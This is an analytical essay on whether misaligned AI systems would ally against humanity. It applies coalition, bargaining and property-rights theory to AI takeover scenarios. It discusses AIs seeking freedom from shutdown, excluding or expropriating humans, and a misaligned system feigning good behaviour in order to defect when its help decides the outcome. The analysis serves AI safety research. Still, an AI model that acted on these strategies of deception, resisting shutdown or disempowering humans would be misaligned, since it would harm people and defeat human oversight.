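Barnett expects human wages to collapse eventually, but he thinks AIs with different goals would probably compromise with people rather than go to war. He argues that economists routinely model people, firms and countries as if they cared nothing for one another, and that these models rarely predict that war is normal. He sees no good reason to think that uncertainty about each other's strength, an inability to make binding commitments, or stakes that can't be divided would prevent a deal between humans and AIs. He put the probability that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at about 5 percent, assuming that transformative AI (AI at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution) arrives this century.

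The cryptographer Wei Dai has challenged this reasoning in online exchanges with Barnett. Goldstein writes in his forum introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that one of these exchanges partly inspired the paper. Dai argues that the simplest model predicts peace but many more realistic ones predict war. For example, AIs might put their chance of winning at 99 percent while humans put their own at 50 percent. He also asks how people could know that AIs wouldn't dispossess them later, once the AIs were stronger. Barnett accepts that human irrationality could cause a war, but replies that people are already irrational and most still live in peace at any given time.

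Barnett makes a strong case that different goals alone don't lead to war. But Fearon's theory predicts conflict when one side expects the other to become many times stronger within a few years, and most states at peace today don't expect that of their neighbours. Goldstein's reasons to expect conflict are therefore more convincing for the period when AIs are catching up with humans. Once AIs are far ahead, the two sides should find it easier to agree about who would win a war, but humans would have much less to bargain with.

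A peaceful settlement could also leave humans with very little. If the alliance had a 99.9 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 0.1 percent of the total, humans could expect a deal worth between about 0.1 and 0.2 percent of the total. That share of Earth would be far too little. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would need about 4 percent of the world's land just to live on, and farming now takes up about a third of the world's land. The same share of the Sun's output would be lavish, since 0.1 percent of it is about two million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Humans would therefore do much better if they could postpone the division until the AIs had expanded into space, provided the AIs didn't need to use up Earth to get there.

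Greenblatt's 25 percent is the chance of extinction if a takeover has already happened. If a takeover had a 20 percent chance of happening, his figure would imply a 5 percent chance of extinction, the same as Barnett's. Neither figure includes outcomes in which people are disempowered but survive. In theory, humans who knew how strong the alliance was could raise their offer until seizure was no longer worthwhile, which would make the second premise false. If the alliance were very strong, however, humans might have to agree to their own disempowerment to avoid a war.

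## Winning coalitions and the bargaining value of a weak player

AIs can bargain with humans as an alliance only if each first chooses the other AIs over humans as partners. Sociologists, political scientists and mathematicians have studied such choices since the 1940s, usually by asking who will form a winning coalition, a group strong enough to impose its will on everyone else. The third premise of the alliance argument is that AIs could form a winning coalition against humans, and the fourth is that they would prefer one another as partners. In some simple cases the third is true but the fourth is false, because humans are weak.

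### Why a weak partner can be attractive

Suppose system A has a strength of 4, system B has 3 and humans have 2, and any group with more than half of the total can take everything. No party can win alone, but any two can win together.

The sociologist Theodore Caplow analysed groups of three like this one in 1956. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restates his theory mathematically. In Caplow's account, each party wants to control as many others as it can. The stronger partner in a coalition controls the weaker one, and both control whoever they leave out. If B joins A, both control humans, but A also controls B. If B joins humans, it controls both other parties. B therefore has a strong reason to join humans and none to join A. In Shenoy's model, an alliance of A and B can form but doesn't last, because B and humans would both gain if B switched sides.

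William Gamson, also a sociologist, reached a similar result in 1961 by looking at shares rather than control. He proposed that people expect each partner to demand a share of the winnings proportional to the strength it contributes. The table applies this rule to the example.

| Winning pair | Combined strength | A's share | B's share | Humans' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 4/7 (57%) | 3/7 (43%) | 0 |
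| A and humans | 6 | 4/6 (67%) | 0 | 2/6 (33%) |
| B and humans | 5 | 0 | 3/5 (60%) | 2/5 (40%) |

Both AIs would rather partner with humans than with each other, because humans contribute enough to win and ask for the least. Humans do better with B than with A, so B and humans choose each other.

People playing a board game with these strengths behaved much as Gamson's rule suggests. Shenoy describes an experiment, published by the psychologists Vinacke and Arkoff in 1957, in which three players raced for a prize of 100 points. Each player moved forward by the roll of a shared die multiplied by their strength, so the strongest would always win unless the other two allied. Allies pooled their strength and agreed how to divide the prize. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, the two weakest players allied in 59 of 90 games, the strongest and weakest in 20, and the two strongest in 9. The weakest player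 was in the winning pair 79 times. But with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, where the strongest player could beat the other two together, no alliance formed in 60 of the 90 games.

The political scientist William Riker argued more generally in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that coalitions grow just large enough to be sure of winning, since every unnecessary member takes a share of the prize. Damiani (2026) explains in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* that this "size principle" assumes rational players with perfect information who can pay one another, and a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Damiani adds that Riker argued for the principle mostly in words and never gave a fully general proof. If the principle holds for AIs, five equal systems would not all unite against humanity. Three would be enough to win, so they would leave out the other two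 as well as humans.

### What each party is worth

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to calculate a party's bargaining value. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes this value as the party's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. If A, B and humans join a coalition one at a time in random order, and whoever turns a losing group into a winning one gets the whole prize, a party's Shapley value is its average prize over all possible orders. With strengths of 4, 3 and 2, any two of them can win together, so the second to join always gets the prize. Each party is second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third. Humans therefore have as much bargaining value as A, despite having only 22 percent of the total strength.

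Equal value doesn't guarantee humans a third of the total, because two parties can always abandon an agreement for a better deal. The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by breaking away, and here it is empty. Suppose B and humans agree to split everything 60–40. A can offer humans half and keep the other half, which leaves both better off. B, now left with nothing, can offer A 55 percent and keep 45, and humans can then make B a better offer. The same is true of any split, since at least one party gets something and the other two could divide that share between them. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) interprets an empty core as strong instability. Neither humans nor A could therefore count on keeping B as an ally.

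Shenoy proves that the instability disappears if everyone sticks to Gamson's proportional shares. The winning coalition with the least combined strength, here B and humans, is then stable because no group can offer all its members more. Stability depends on whether AIs would follow a proportional rule or bargain over every share.

There is evidence that people behave in both ways. Kamm and Siegenthaler (2022), in *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining*, note that in most models a party's bargaining power comes from its ability to form different majorities, while in real negotiations in parliamentary democracies parties typically get shares in proportion to their votes. But in laboratory experiments for *Power illusion in coalitional bargaining*, Maaser, Paetzel and Traub (2019) varied the number of votes without changing who could win, and the initial effects shrank or vanished as players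 gained experience. Skilled AI bargainers might likewise notice that humans are as necessary as anyone else and expect them to demand as large a share. Humans would then no longer be the partner who asks for least. If each pair were equally likely, humans would be in the winning pair two thirds of the time, compared with 88 percent in the board game.

Making the first offer could matter more than strength or necessity. In a standard model by the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn, a randomly chosen party proposes a division and a majority accepts or rejects it. If there are three equally necessary parties and a rejection leads to another random draw, each party can expect a third by waiting. The proposer therefore needs to offer only one partner a third and can keep two thirds. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining* contrasts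 the proposer's large advantage in this model with the proportional shares that studies of coalition governments have found. If AIs could make offers in seconds while governments took weeks, the AIs might nearly always be the proposers. Humans might still get into the winning coalition, but on poor terms.

### Why one more AI can make humans worthless

Humans lose this bargaining value if every coalition that wins with them would also win without them. Suppose there are five AIs with a strength of 2 each, and humans have a strength of 0.5. The total is 10.5, so a coalition needs more than 5.25 to win. Any three AIs have 6 and win by themselves, while two AIs have only 4.5 even with human help. Humans never turn a losing group into a winning one, so their Shapley value is zero.

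If one AI drops out, the total falls to 8.5 and a coalition needs more than 4.25. Two AIs have 4, so they need either humans or a third AI to win. Any three of the five parties can therefore win, and humans have one fifth of the bargaining value, the same as an AI four times as strong.

Human strength hardly matters in either case. With four equal AIs, humans would still be worth one fifth at a strength of 0.01, because two AIs would need only a tiny addition to beat the other two. With five AIs, humans would still be worth nothing at a strength of 1.9. Humans' value depends on whether the AIs can divide into two camps whose strengths differ by less than humans' own. Four equal AIs can split evenly, but the closest split five can manage is 6 against 4, and humans with a strength below 2 are too weak to make up the difference.

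Humans can regain bargaining value if the AIs differ in strength, even if the AIs' total strength stays the same. Suppose the five AIs have strengths of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The strongest AI and one of the AIs with strength 2 have a combined strength of 5, and so do the other three, so humans can decide which side wins. Humans' Shapley value is now one tenth.

Serrano gives similar examples from a parliament with 100 seats, where a majority needs 51. If two large parties have 48 seats each and four small ones have one each, every small party has a Shapley value of 0.1. If instead the large parties have 46 seats each, a middle party has 5, and three small ones have one each, then the small parties have a value of zero and the middle party has the same value as each large one.

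These sharp changes make it risky to base a safety plan on an exact count of AIs. Nobody could measure the strength of real AIs well enough to know whether two camps would be almost equal, and one new model or a merger could change the answer. Humans who don't know the strengths should consider how often they could tip the balance across many possible cases. They could do so less often as they get weaker relative to the usual gap between camps.

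### From votes to a contest of force

The calculations so far assume that strength works like votes, so a coalition with 51 percent of it gets everything. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin study coalitions whose members have "guns" instead of votes, but in their model too, a group with enough power becomes the ruling coalition and decides how to divide resources. The outcome of a real conflict is less certain. If AIs A and B each had a strength of 100 and humans had 1, human help would decide a vote between the AIs but would barely change either one's chance of winning a war.

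If a coalition's chance of winning instead equals its share of total strength, humans have a Shapley value of 4.8 percent with five AIs of strength 2 and 5.9 percent with four. The jump from zero to one fifth disappears because human help always improves a coalition's odds a little but never decides the outcome.

This assumption also removes any reason to choose one partner over another if partners divide the prize by Gamson's rule. B has a 7/9 chance of getting 3/7 of the prize with A and a 5/9 chance of getting 3/5 with humans, so it can expect one third either way. But a larger advantage in strength may improve the chance of winning by more than this assumption implies. The last column of the table assumes that the odds of victory equal the ratio of the squares of the two sides' strengths, so a side twice as strong has odds of four to one.

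| Party and partner | Stronger side always wins | Chance equals share of strength | Odds follow squared strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 57% | 44% | 52.8% |
| A with humans | 67% | 44% | 53.3% |
| B with A | 43% | 33% | 39.6% |
| B with humans | 60% | 33% | 36.6% |
| Humans with A | 33% | 22% | 26.7% |
| Humans with B | 40% | 22% | 24.4% |

In the last column, B prefers A because B and humans would have only a 61 percent chance of beating A. But A, the leading AI, slightly prefers humans, and humans prefer A, so those two would pair up against B. Humans would still be in the winning pair, though A's preference is so slight that a small change in the assumptions could reverse it. In general, B prefers humans only if its chance of winning with them is more than five sevenths (about 71 percent) of its chance with A.

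Uncertainty about their strength also makes humans less attractive as allies. Damiani describes an example of Riker's in which two loyal blocs of 48 compete for five independent members, and each bloc needs three of them. If a bloc doesn't know who will accept, it may make offers to four or five. An AI might want a margin for the same reason. Suppose B isn't sure whether humans have a strength of 2 or only 0.5. An alliance with A would win either way, but an alliance with humans might have 5 against A's 4, or it might have 3.5 and lose.

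### Costly wars and prizes that parties can't share

The simple model also assumes that fighting destroys nothing. If it does, the three parties may prefer an agreement that includes all of them. Suppose any two parties could seize everything but would destroy a fraction *c* of it. Under an equal three-way split, each pair already has two thirds, so no pair gains by fighting if

1 − *c* ≤ 2/3.

The core is therefore no longer empty if war would destroy at least a third of the prize. If war would destroy only 5 percent, two parties could still gain a great deal by excluding the third party.

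War may also destroy more when the opponent is strong, which favours attacking the weakest party. Humans' weakness means they would accept a small share as a partner, but it also makes them easier to defeat. Suppose A and B could defeat humans while destroying 5 percent of the prize. Under Gamson's rule, B would get 3/7 of the remainder, or about 41 percent of the original prize. B would do better by joining humans against A only if that war destroyed less than about 32 percent of the prize.

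Gamson's rule and Riker's principle both assume that partners can divide the winnings, like chips. But freedom from human shutdown is a nonrival good, so adding members to an alliance leaves no less of it for the others. An alliance formed to secure it could therefore be much larger than Riker's principle predicts. Humans also can't offer B that freedom in full while keeping control of its off switch. If B cares mostly about escaping shutdown, 60 percent of the chips might not win it over.

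Humans can also benefit when the parties want different things, as in the settlement that leaves Earth to Elara-3 in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. If B wanted distant resources and humans mainly wanted a safe Earth, both could get most of what they wanted. B might then give up less by joining humans than by joining an AI that wanted the same resources. This advantage would be smaller if B needed Earth's factories to reach space, because B and humans would have to agree on who used them first.

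### How growth changes the balance

Rapid AI growth can quickly end humans' bargaining power, even if humans lose none of their strength. Suppose again that A starts at 4, B at 3 and humans at 2, but the AIs double in strength every year while humans stay the same. After one year, A has 8 and B and humans together also have 8, so they can block A but can't defeat it. After that, A can beat the two combined, so B and humans each have a Shapley value of zero.

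B and humans therefore have about a year in which an alliance against A could win. B has as much reason to hurry as humans do, since it is about to lose the same bargaining power. A benefits from delay, because if it can prevent that alliance for a year, it won't need either B or humans. Any concession it makes in the meantime only has to delay the alliance.

The outcome depends on how far apart the AIs become. If A and B both started at 4 and grew at the same rate, humans could tip a vote between them forever, but the humans' contribution to a war would soon be trivial. Competition between evenly matched AI developers therefore preserves humans' bargaining power for longer than a runaway lead does, but not indefinitely. Humans would also need to increase their own strength, for example by keeping control of chips and electricity or by building AIs that are loyal to them.

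Growth also makes the alliance with B less attractive to humans. If they helped B defeat A, B would already be stronger than they were and still growing, and it might turn on them next (see *The fear of being the next one excluded*). B would also have doubts about whether humans would keep the bargain (see *Whether humans can be parties to a binding deal*). A party's Shapley value measures how much others need it now, so a high value doesn't mean they will treat it well once they have won.

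### A coalition of partly aligned AIs

The examples also assume that AIs care only about their own share. Ruthenis (2023), in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, argues that AIs hostile to one another would still unite against humans because they could negotiate with each other more easily. One commenter objected that the essay ignored AIs that partly share human goals. The commenter thought these AIs would probably gather around humanity, using their partial alignment to it as a focal point, and that the misaligned AIs might then form a counter-alliance. Ruthenis replied that many people hold the position he had attacked, but conceded that it was not the strongest version of the argument.

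Humanity is a plausible focal point because developers try to train every system to do what people want. Systems whose training partly worked would therefore share some concern for people, while training can go wrong in countless ways. A, which wants ratings, has no particular reason to care about B's theorems. An AI that cares somewhat about people has a reason to help both humans and other AIs that care about humans.

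Such an AI could protect humans even when humans have no bargaining power. In the example with five AIs of strength 2 each, humans have a strength of 0.5 and a Shapley value of zero. If three of the AIs care enough about people to side with them, that coalition has 6.5 of the total 10.5 and wins. The three AIs would win without human help, but they side with humans because they don't want humans to lose.

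If only two AIs are partly aligned, they and humans have a combined strength of 4.5, against 6 for the three misaligned AIs. The misaligned AIs can win only if they all stay together. If they plan to split everything equally, the human side could try to win one over by offering it more than a third. That would raise the human side's strength to 6.5 and leave the other two misaligned AIs with 4. Those two could then raise their own offer, so the result would depend on how much each side was prepared to give up and whose promises the undecided AI believed.

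Partial alignment makes a coalition harder to break, but not unbreakable. In the three-party example, if B and humans agree to an equal split and each values the other's share half as much as its own, each is as well off as it would be with 75 percent for itself and nothing for the other. To win one of them away, A has to offer more than 75 percent and keep less than 25. If neither cared about the other, just over 50 percent would be enough.

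The objection is persuasive against the strong claim that misaligned AIs would ally against humanity and win by default. It makes the third premise, that the alliance could overpower humans and their defenders, much less certain. But it still allows for an alliance of misaligned AIs, which the fourth premise predicts. It also doesn't apply if every powerful AI is thoroughly misaligned, though the commenter considered that unlikely. Finally, the objection requires partly aligned AIs to recognize one another. A misaligned system that had learned to look well behaved could join the human side, find out its plans and switch sides when its help would decide the outcome.

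The commenter compared the two camps to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. He argued that the Allies had democracy as a focal point, while Germany and Japan formed a coalition of necessity and would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. But the Soviet Union did much of the fighting on the Allied side and was not a democracy, which weakens the comparison. Shared values may have held some of the Allies together, but those countries needed a partner with quite different values to win. This suggests that a coalition of partly aligned AIs might also have to recruit a misaligned AI and deal with it afterwards.

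The two also disagreed about colonial history, which Ruthenis had used as a model for AIs and humans. In his story, two industrial nations that hate each other still make a deal at the expense of a tribe that tries to play them against each other. The commenter replied that colonial powers mostly competed and fought, and that tribes took sides in their wars. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized ended up better off. The commenter didn't claim that they generally had, but said that outcomes varied greatly and that the choice of ally seemed to matter. The Cherokee, for example, fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Yet the United States forced most of the Cherokee off their land in the 1830s, when no rival colonial power in the region could still use their help.

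## The fear of being the next one excluded

If systems A and B defeated humanity together, A, the stronger, could then defeat B too. B may foresee this, which would give it a reason to stay out of the alliance, and perhaps to defend humans, since A can't turn on B so easily while humans still have power. This is the main objection to the sixth premise, that the alliance would hold long enough to succeed. The objection works only if B is safer with humans around, and often it wouldn't be.

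### When nobody can promise to stop

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008) for regimes where no court makes the powerful keep their promises. Egorov and Sonin restate the model in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), a survey of research on dictatorship. Each party has some strength, and any group with more than half of the total can eliminate everyone else. The survivors then face the same choice, and the eliminations continue until the remaining group is stable. No party can commit in advance not to eliminate others in the next round. Survivors absorb the strength of the eliminated in proportion to their own, and the final group divides the prize in the same way.

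A winning coalition is self-enforcing if no stable subgroup inside it could take it over. An unstable subgroup, one that would fall apart after winning, is no threat because the members who would lose out next won't join it.

A single party is always stable, but two unequal parties never are, because the stronger eliminates the weaker. Three parties are stable if none is stronger than the other two combined, since any two that eliminated the third would then be an unstable pair. The table applies this to the earlier example, where A has a strength of 4, B has 3 and humans have 2.

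| Proposed attack | Strengths left | What would happen next | Who refuses to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B against humans | 4 and 3 | A eliminates B | B |
| A and humans against B | 4 and 2 | A eliminates humans | Humans |
| B and humans against A | 3 and 2 | B eliminates humans | Humans |

All three therefore survive, and humans keep two ninths of the total. B could have had three sevenths by joining A, but only until A turned on it, so it settles for a lasting third. Humans also lose B as an ally. The two were the natural pair when partners could rely on each other, but now humans have to refuse B for the same reason that B refuses A.

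B might avoid this problem by taking 1.5 of the humans' strength and leaving A 0.5, so that both end up with 4.5 and neither can dominate the other. But A would have to accept the smaller share while it was still stronger, and the two would then have to grow at the same rate. B also has reason to fear being excluded only if it cares about the future, since an AI with a short deadline has little to fear from a partner that will turn on it after the deadline.

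### Three AIs that don't need humans

Now suppose three AIs have strengths of 4, 3.5 and 3, and humans have only 0.4. The three AIs easily outweigh humans. Once humans are gone, no AI is stronger than the other two combined, so none has to fear being excluded next. They form a self-enforcing coalition without humans.

Humans can't prevent this by allying with two of the AIs. The most promising partners are B and C, with strengths of 3.5 and 3. Together with humans, they could defeat A. But with A gone, B would be stronger than C and humans combined, by 3.5 to 3.4, and could eliminate both, so C refuses to join.

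If humans had a strength of 0.6 instead of 0.4, they would be just strong enough to help C hold B in check. B, C and humans would then form a self-enforcing coalition that excluded A, the strongest party. B and C would prefer this coalition to an alliance with A because each would get a larger share. Humans benefit from their strength only if it exceeds 0.5, the gap between B and C.

In the model, humans are protected because another party needs them to keep the balance, not because the AIs have a general fear of purges. In the three-AI case, every AI would hate to be the next victim, but keeping humans around would do almost nothing to prevent that. If A grew by 63 percent while B and C stayed the same size, it could overpower both of them. If humans sided with B and C, A would have to grow by 73 percent. B and C may well worry about A's growth, but that worry gives them little reason to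 fight for humans.

A strong AI can need humans too. Egorov and Sonin illustrate their model with the Soviet leadership, giving Stalin a strength of 20, Beria 10, and Bulganin, Malenkov and Khrushchev 5, 4 and 3. All five are stable together. When Stalin dies, the three weakest have a combined strength of 12 against Beria's 10, and they eliminate him. If humans had Stalin's strength and four AIs had the others', the AIs would have 22 between them and could defeat humans, but only if the strongest AI took part. The other three would then eliminate it, so it has the most reason to keep humans in power. The economists chose these numbers to fit the story, so the example doesn't test the model.

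Egorov and Sonin note that when the parties are equal, a group is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 3, 7 or 15. Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences that all cooperate to leave humanity out. If they were equally strong and couldn't make binding commitments, eleven of them could not safely expel the other nine, because seven of the eleven could then expel the other four. Fifteen could safely expel five, because a group of fifteen is stable. Merging or verified commitments, if available, would weaken the fear of being next, because the coalition would act as a single player. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) remarks that such a coalition, in models with binding agreements, has "no internal politics".

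Real regimes provide some evidence for the model. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Francois, Rainer and Trebbi, who found that ruling coalitions in Africa are relatively large and represent ethnic groups in proportion to their size. This could be because rulers don't purge everyone they could, but it could also be because they fear rebellion by the groups they leave out. Humans with a strength of 0.4 wouldn't pose that danger.

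The model also assumes that the stronger side always wins and loses nothing by fighting, and that every party can tell a strength of 0.4 from one of 0.6. Real AIs probably couldn't judge strength that precisely. Uncertainty could help humans a little, since an AI that isn't sure whether it will need them may prefer to keep them. It could equally lead an AI to attack in the mistaken belief that its coalition was balanced. Partners may also need each other for more than strength, as Agent-4 and Deep-2 do in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, and their alliance can then last longer than the model predicts.

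### Property rights as a common defence

Some economists and writers think humans could be safe even when nobody needs them to maintain a balance of power. They argue that expropriating one group makes every other owner less secure, so AIs that own property would leave human property alone.

Robin Hanson gave an early version of this argument in *Prefer law to values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compared living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need a population that respects their property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous retirement if robots kept the peace with humans using the same law they used among themselves.

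Barnett points out that well-run countries don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, although they easily could. If they did, younger people would wonder whether they were next. He expects AIs to be much better than humans at accumulating wealth, so they would have the most to lose if property became insecure.

Guive gives the fullest statement of this argument in *The case for AI property rights*, beginning with the example of Alaska. The state's wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it by stripping Alaskans of their rights through a constitutional amendment, or by winning a civil war against them. Guive thinks they don't, mainly because such a seizure would destroy trust in property everywhere. People whose own property was untouched would still suffer, because others would stop working and investing and there would be little to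 buy. As evidence, he cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry, requisitioned crops and banned private trade, and the economy collapsed.

On this view, secure property is a focal point even for AIs that don't like, fear or trade with humans. The AIs do have to own something, which is why Guive wants to give them property rights.

A simple calculation shows how much fear the argument needs. Let *h* be the fraction of all property that humans own, and let AIs own the rest. If the AIs seized the humans' share and divided it in proportion to what each already had, every AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Let *x* be the probability that the precedent later costs an AI everything it has. If its property would otherwise be safe, fighting is free and the AI values wealth in proportion to the amount, seizure pays only when

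*x* < *h*.

If humans own 90 percent of everything, an AI would object to seizing their property only if it saw at least a 90 percent chance of becoming a later victim, but if humans own 1 percent, a 1 percent chance is enough. Damage to the economy counts against a seizure in the same way, so in the 1 percent case, a seizure that shrank every AI's wealth by 1 percent would also be pointless.

The argument is therefore weakest when humans are rich but no longer powerful, and it gets stronger as AIs come to own most things lawfully. Humans start out owning nearly everything, so they would have to get through a period in which AIs are strong enough to take what they haven't yet earned. Guive's proposal makes sense for this reason, since an AI that can earn and save reduces *h* without a fight.

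### A law among AIs only

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. If you see a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn, you don't conclude that he will rob you. If humans couldn't put up much of a fight, two AIs could likewise agree on what belongs to each of them without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

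They think *x* is close to zero. If every AI understands that the rule covers only AIs, taking from humans sets no precedent for taking from AIs, and even 1 percent of the world's property is worth seizing.

History gives Yudkowsky and Soares a good deal of support. They note that people didn't respect the property of other cultures until relatively recently. American settlers took land from Native Americans for generations while their own deeds remained fairly secure. Guive replies that this hurt the settlers too, because the removal of the Cherokee made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened the wars that followed. He may be right, but his argument needs the insiders to be afraid. The resistance he describes came from the victims and from others who expected the same treatment, not from settlers who had started to doubt their own titles.

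His two main examples have a similar weakness. The Bolsheviks took from factory owners, traders and peasants alike, so their failure is evidence about abolishing property in general, and much weaker evidence about robbing one clearly marked group. Alaska has the same legal standing as the other 49 states, so if they robbed it, nothing would distinguish it from any other state. Humans differ from AIs in many more ways than Alaska differs from other states.

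The comparison of humans to a hen is also imperfect, because AIs that grew up in the human economy would have bought property from humans, borrowed money from them and held shares in their companies. If A rented its data centre from a pension fund and B had lent money to the same fund, A and B would disagree about who owned the building after the fund's property was confiscated. Econlib (2016) quotes *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a society of emulated human minds, in which he expects the emulations to be reluctant to expropriate humans if both rely on the same or closely interconnected legal, financial and political systems. The review calls his argument much weaker than it looks. These ties do complicate seizure, but AIs that could agree on how to divide the world could probably settle the resulting ownership disputes too.

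Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the power there, though nobody could say when or how. Hanson's retirees, by contrast, own a modest share of a very rich world. The temptation is enormous when *h* is near 1 and slight when it is near zero, so both predictions could be right about different stages of the same economy.

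### When a line between insiders and outsiders holds

A rule that protects only AIs has to be stable, or AIs will again fear being the next ones excluded. In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace discusses when such a rule is stable. She describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is being dominated. If a majority loots a minority, it becomes a smaller group with a precedent for looting minorities, and many of its members should then expect to be in the next minority looted. But she thinks that if an obvious boundary unlike any other separates the victims from everyone else, the looting may look like a special case, and the remaining members have less to fear.

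Grace also explains why the example of people over 80 is weaker evidence than Barnett wants. Societies don't rob the elderly or the left-handed, but compassion could explain that as well as law does. She suggests looking at people most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. She says she hasn't looked into it extensively, but her impression is that societies treat these groups terribly compared with other people, though usually much better than they would without law. Even if she is right, people can be treated better than they would be without law and still lose nearly everything.

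Insiders also have to notice when someone breaks the rule against one of them. Egorov and Sonin describe a model of ruling parties by Gehlbach and Keefer in which members differ from everyone else only in this way. Members find out when the leadership takes another member's property, so they have an incentive to protect one another, but nobody else learns of it when the leadership takes an outsider's property. Insiders can thus be secure for a long time while outsiders are not. AIs that shared records of every transaction would be well placed to run such a system, and they could exclude humans by not acting when humans were the victims.

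Noticing isn't enough if the insiders can't agree on what to do. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, made harder by differences between them. AIs that differed greatly in strength, or in what they owned, might not all defend a victim that few of them resembled.

Guive lists three lines that AIs might draw instead of keeping the existing system, each of which excludes different parties. He grants that his argument fails if AIs would gain more than they lose by switching to one of them.

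| Whose property is safe | Who is left out | Which AIs have reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Every present owner's | Nobody | Those that expect to gain from seizure |
| AIs' only | Humans | Those whose wealth depends on humans |
| That of parties with superhuman skill at coordination | Humans and less capable AIs | Less capable AIs, and those that expect to fall behind |
| A single superintelligence's | Everyone else | All the others |

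Humans should worry most about the second line, because it is easy to see and threatens few AIs. The third would take more from more parties, but it would make humans and weaker AIs allies. It also has no obvious stopping point, since skill comes in degrees and any group near the bottom could be excluded next.

Guive thinks the fourth line would matter only if one AI rapidly surpassed everyone. He put the chance of runaway software improvement at 5 to 10 percent, at a time when leading models still struggled to book a flight. Otherwise he expects AIs to enter the economy gradually and come to depend on its property system. He compares the result to an ice-cream seller on a beach, who is safe from Amazon even though Amazon is far better at organising anything. But the seller lives under a government stronger than Amazon that would punish theft. The comparison helps only if a similar authority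 stands above the AIs, or if the AIs together fill that role.

His survey of conquests is more useful. The British let some Indian royal houses keep their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors seized everything. His closest example of rational total expropriation is nineteenth-century Tasmania, where a far more advanced society suddenly met a small one that had no authorities to negotiate with. He infers that AIs are more likely to expropriate humans if they arrive as a separate and extremely powerful society than if they develop gradually inside mixed organisations. The inference is reasonable, but British rule also depended on Indian princes, soldiers and officials, so the British may have spared the princes more because they were useful than because they respected their titles.

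Grace thinks an obvious boundary between humans and robots would be dangerous. She thinks humans would be safer with a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, and with trade and friendship between humans and robots. For the same reason, she thinks separate laws for the two groups would be a terrible idea (see *Whether the main division would run between AIs and humans*).

### AIs that expect to become obsolete

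An AI might protect the weak because it expects to become weak itself. Barnett suggests that AIs will grow "old" as newer ones outclass them, and that they may come to see humans as one generation in a long series. A rule that let stronger agents dispossess obsolete ones would then threaten nearly every AI in turn.

The earlier calculation gives a rough idea of how strongly this fear would deter A. Say A is 90 percent sure that newer systems will outclass it, and thinks that seizing human property now would make those systems 10 percentage points more likely to take everything A has. The precedent then adds 9 percentage points to A's risk of losing everything, so A would support the seizure only if humans owned more than 9 percent of all property.

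The 10 points are the doubtful part. A rule that protects all AIs would still cover A once it was obsolete, and A could push for that rule while helping to rob humans. Newer AIs might break the rule anyway, but they would do so because A was weak and had something they wanted, and it isn't obvious that A's past treatment of humans would affect their decision much. If they drew the line by ability, A would be excluded along with humans. A therefore has reason to protect humans mainly if it expects newer AIs to draw the line that way and thinks defending humans now would help prevent it.

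Such protection works like a pension scheme, in which each generation supports the previous one and expects the next to support it. A generation that expects no successors has no reason to support the previous one. If AIs concluded that progress was levelling off, the newest could rob all older AIs without fearing that successors would rob them. The generation just before them, foreseeing this, would have less reason to protect its own predecessors.

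An AI that fears obsolescence might also try to stop humans from building anything at all, since they build the systems that would replace it. It would still need the other AIs to stop improving themselves and designing successors, which may be harder to arrange than defeating humanity. But if the AIs could agree on that, the fear of obsolescence would be a reason to join the alliance.

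## Whether humans can be parties to a binding deal

Humans could try to prevent an alliance by offering one AI system a better deal than another system can. The fourth premise, that AIs would prefer one another to humans as partners, rests partly on the claim that humans couldn't bargain on equal terms, because they would negotiate too slowly and neither side could rely on the other's promises. If that is right, owning things that AIs want won't help humans much.

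### Bargaining speed and the story of the tribe

In his 2023 essay, *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis imagines several AIs of similar ability in a world where nobody has solved alignment. He first reviews two older reasons to expect them to unite. One is that better reasoners think more alike, so superintelligent AIs could predict one another well enough to cooperate without communicating. The other is that they could build a joint successor, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do. Humans couldn't check whether the successor served their interests too, and the AIs would have no reason to teach them how, since including humans in the deal would shrink the AIs' shares.

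Ruthenis finds both reasons plausible but unnecessary. In his own argument, the AIs only have to communicate with one another faster and more precisely than with humans. Each extra round of talks gives those present another chance to protect their interests, so the terms gradually shift against anyone who is absent. He thinks this is how oligarchs who fear and hate each other still manage to exploit the same population.

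His main illustration is a story about a tribe caught between two industrial nations that want its land. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other and find local resources, in return for protection and a share of the prosperity. The nation takes the offer seriously, but before it next meets the tribe, it meets its rival many times to argue about territory and trade. It hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in those talks, which makes the rival suspicious and the trap less likely to work. Eventually the rival makes a better offer, and the two nations cheat the tribe together.

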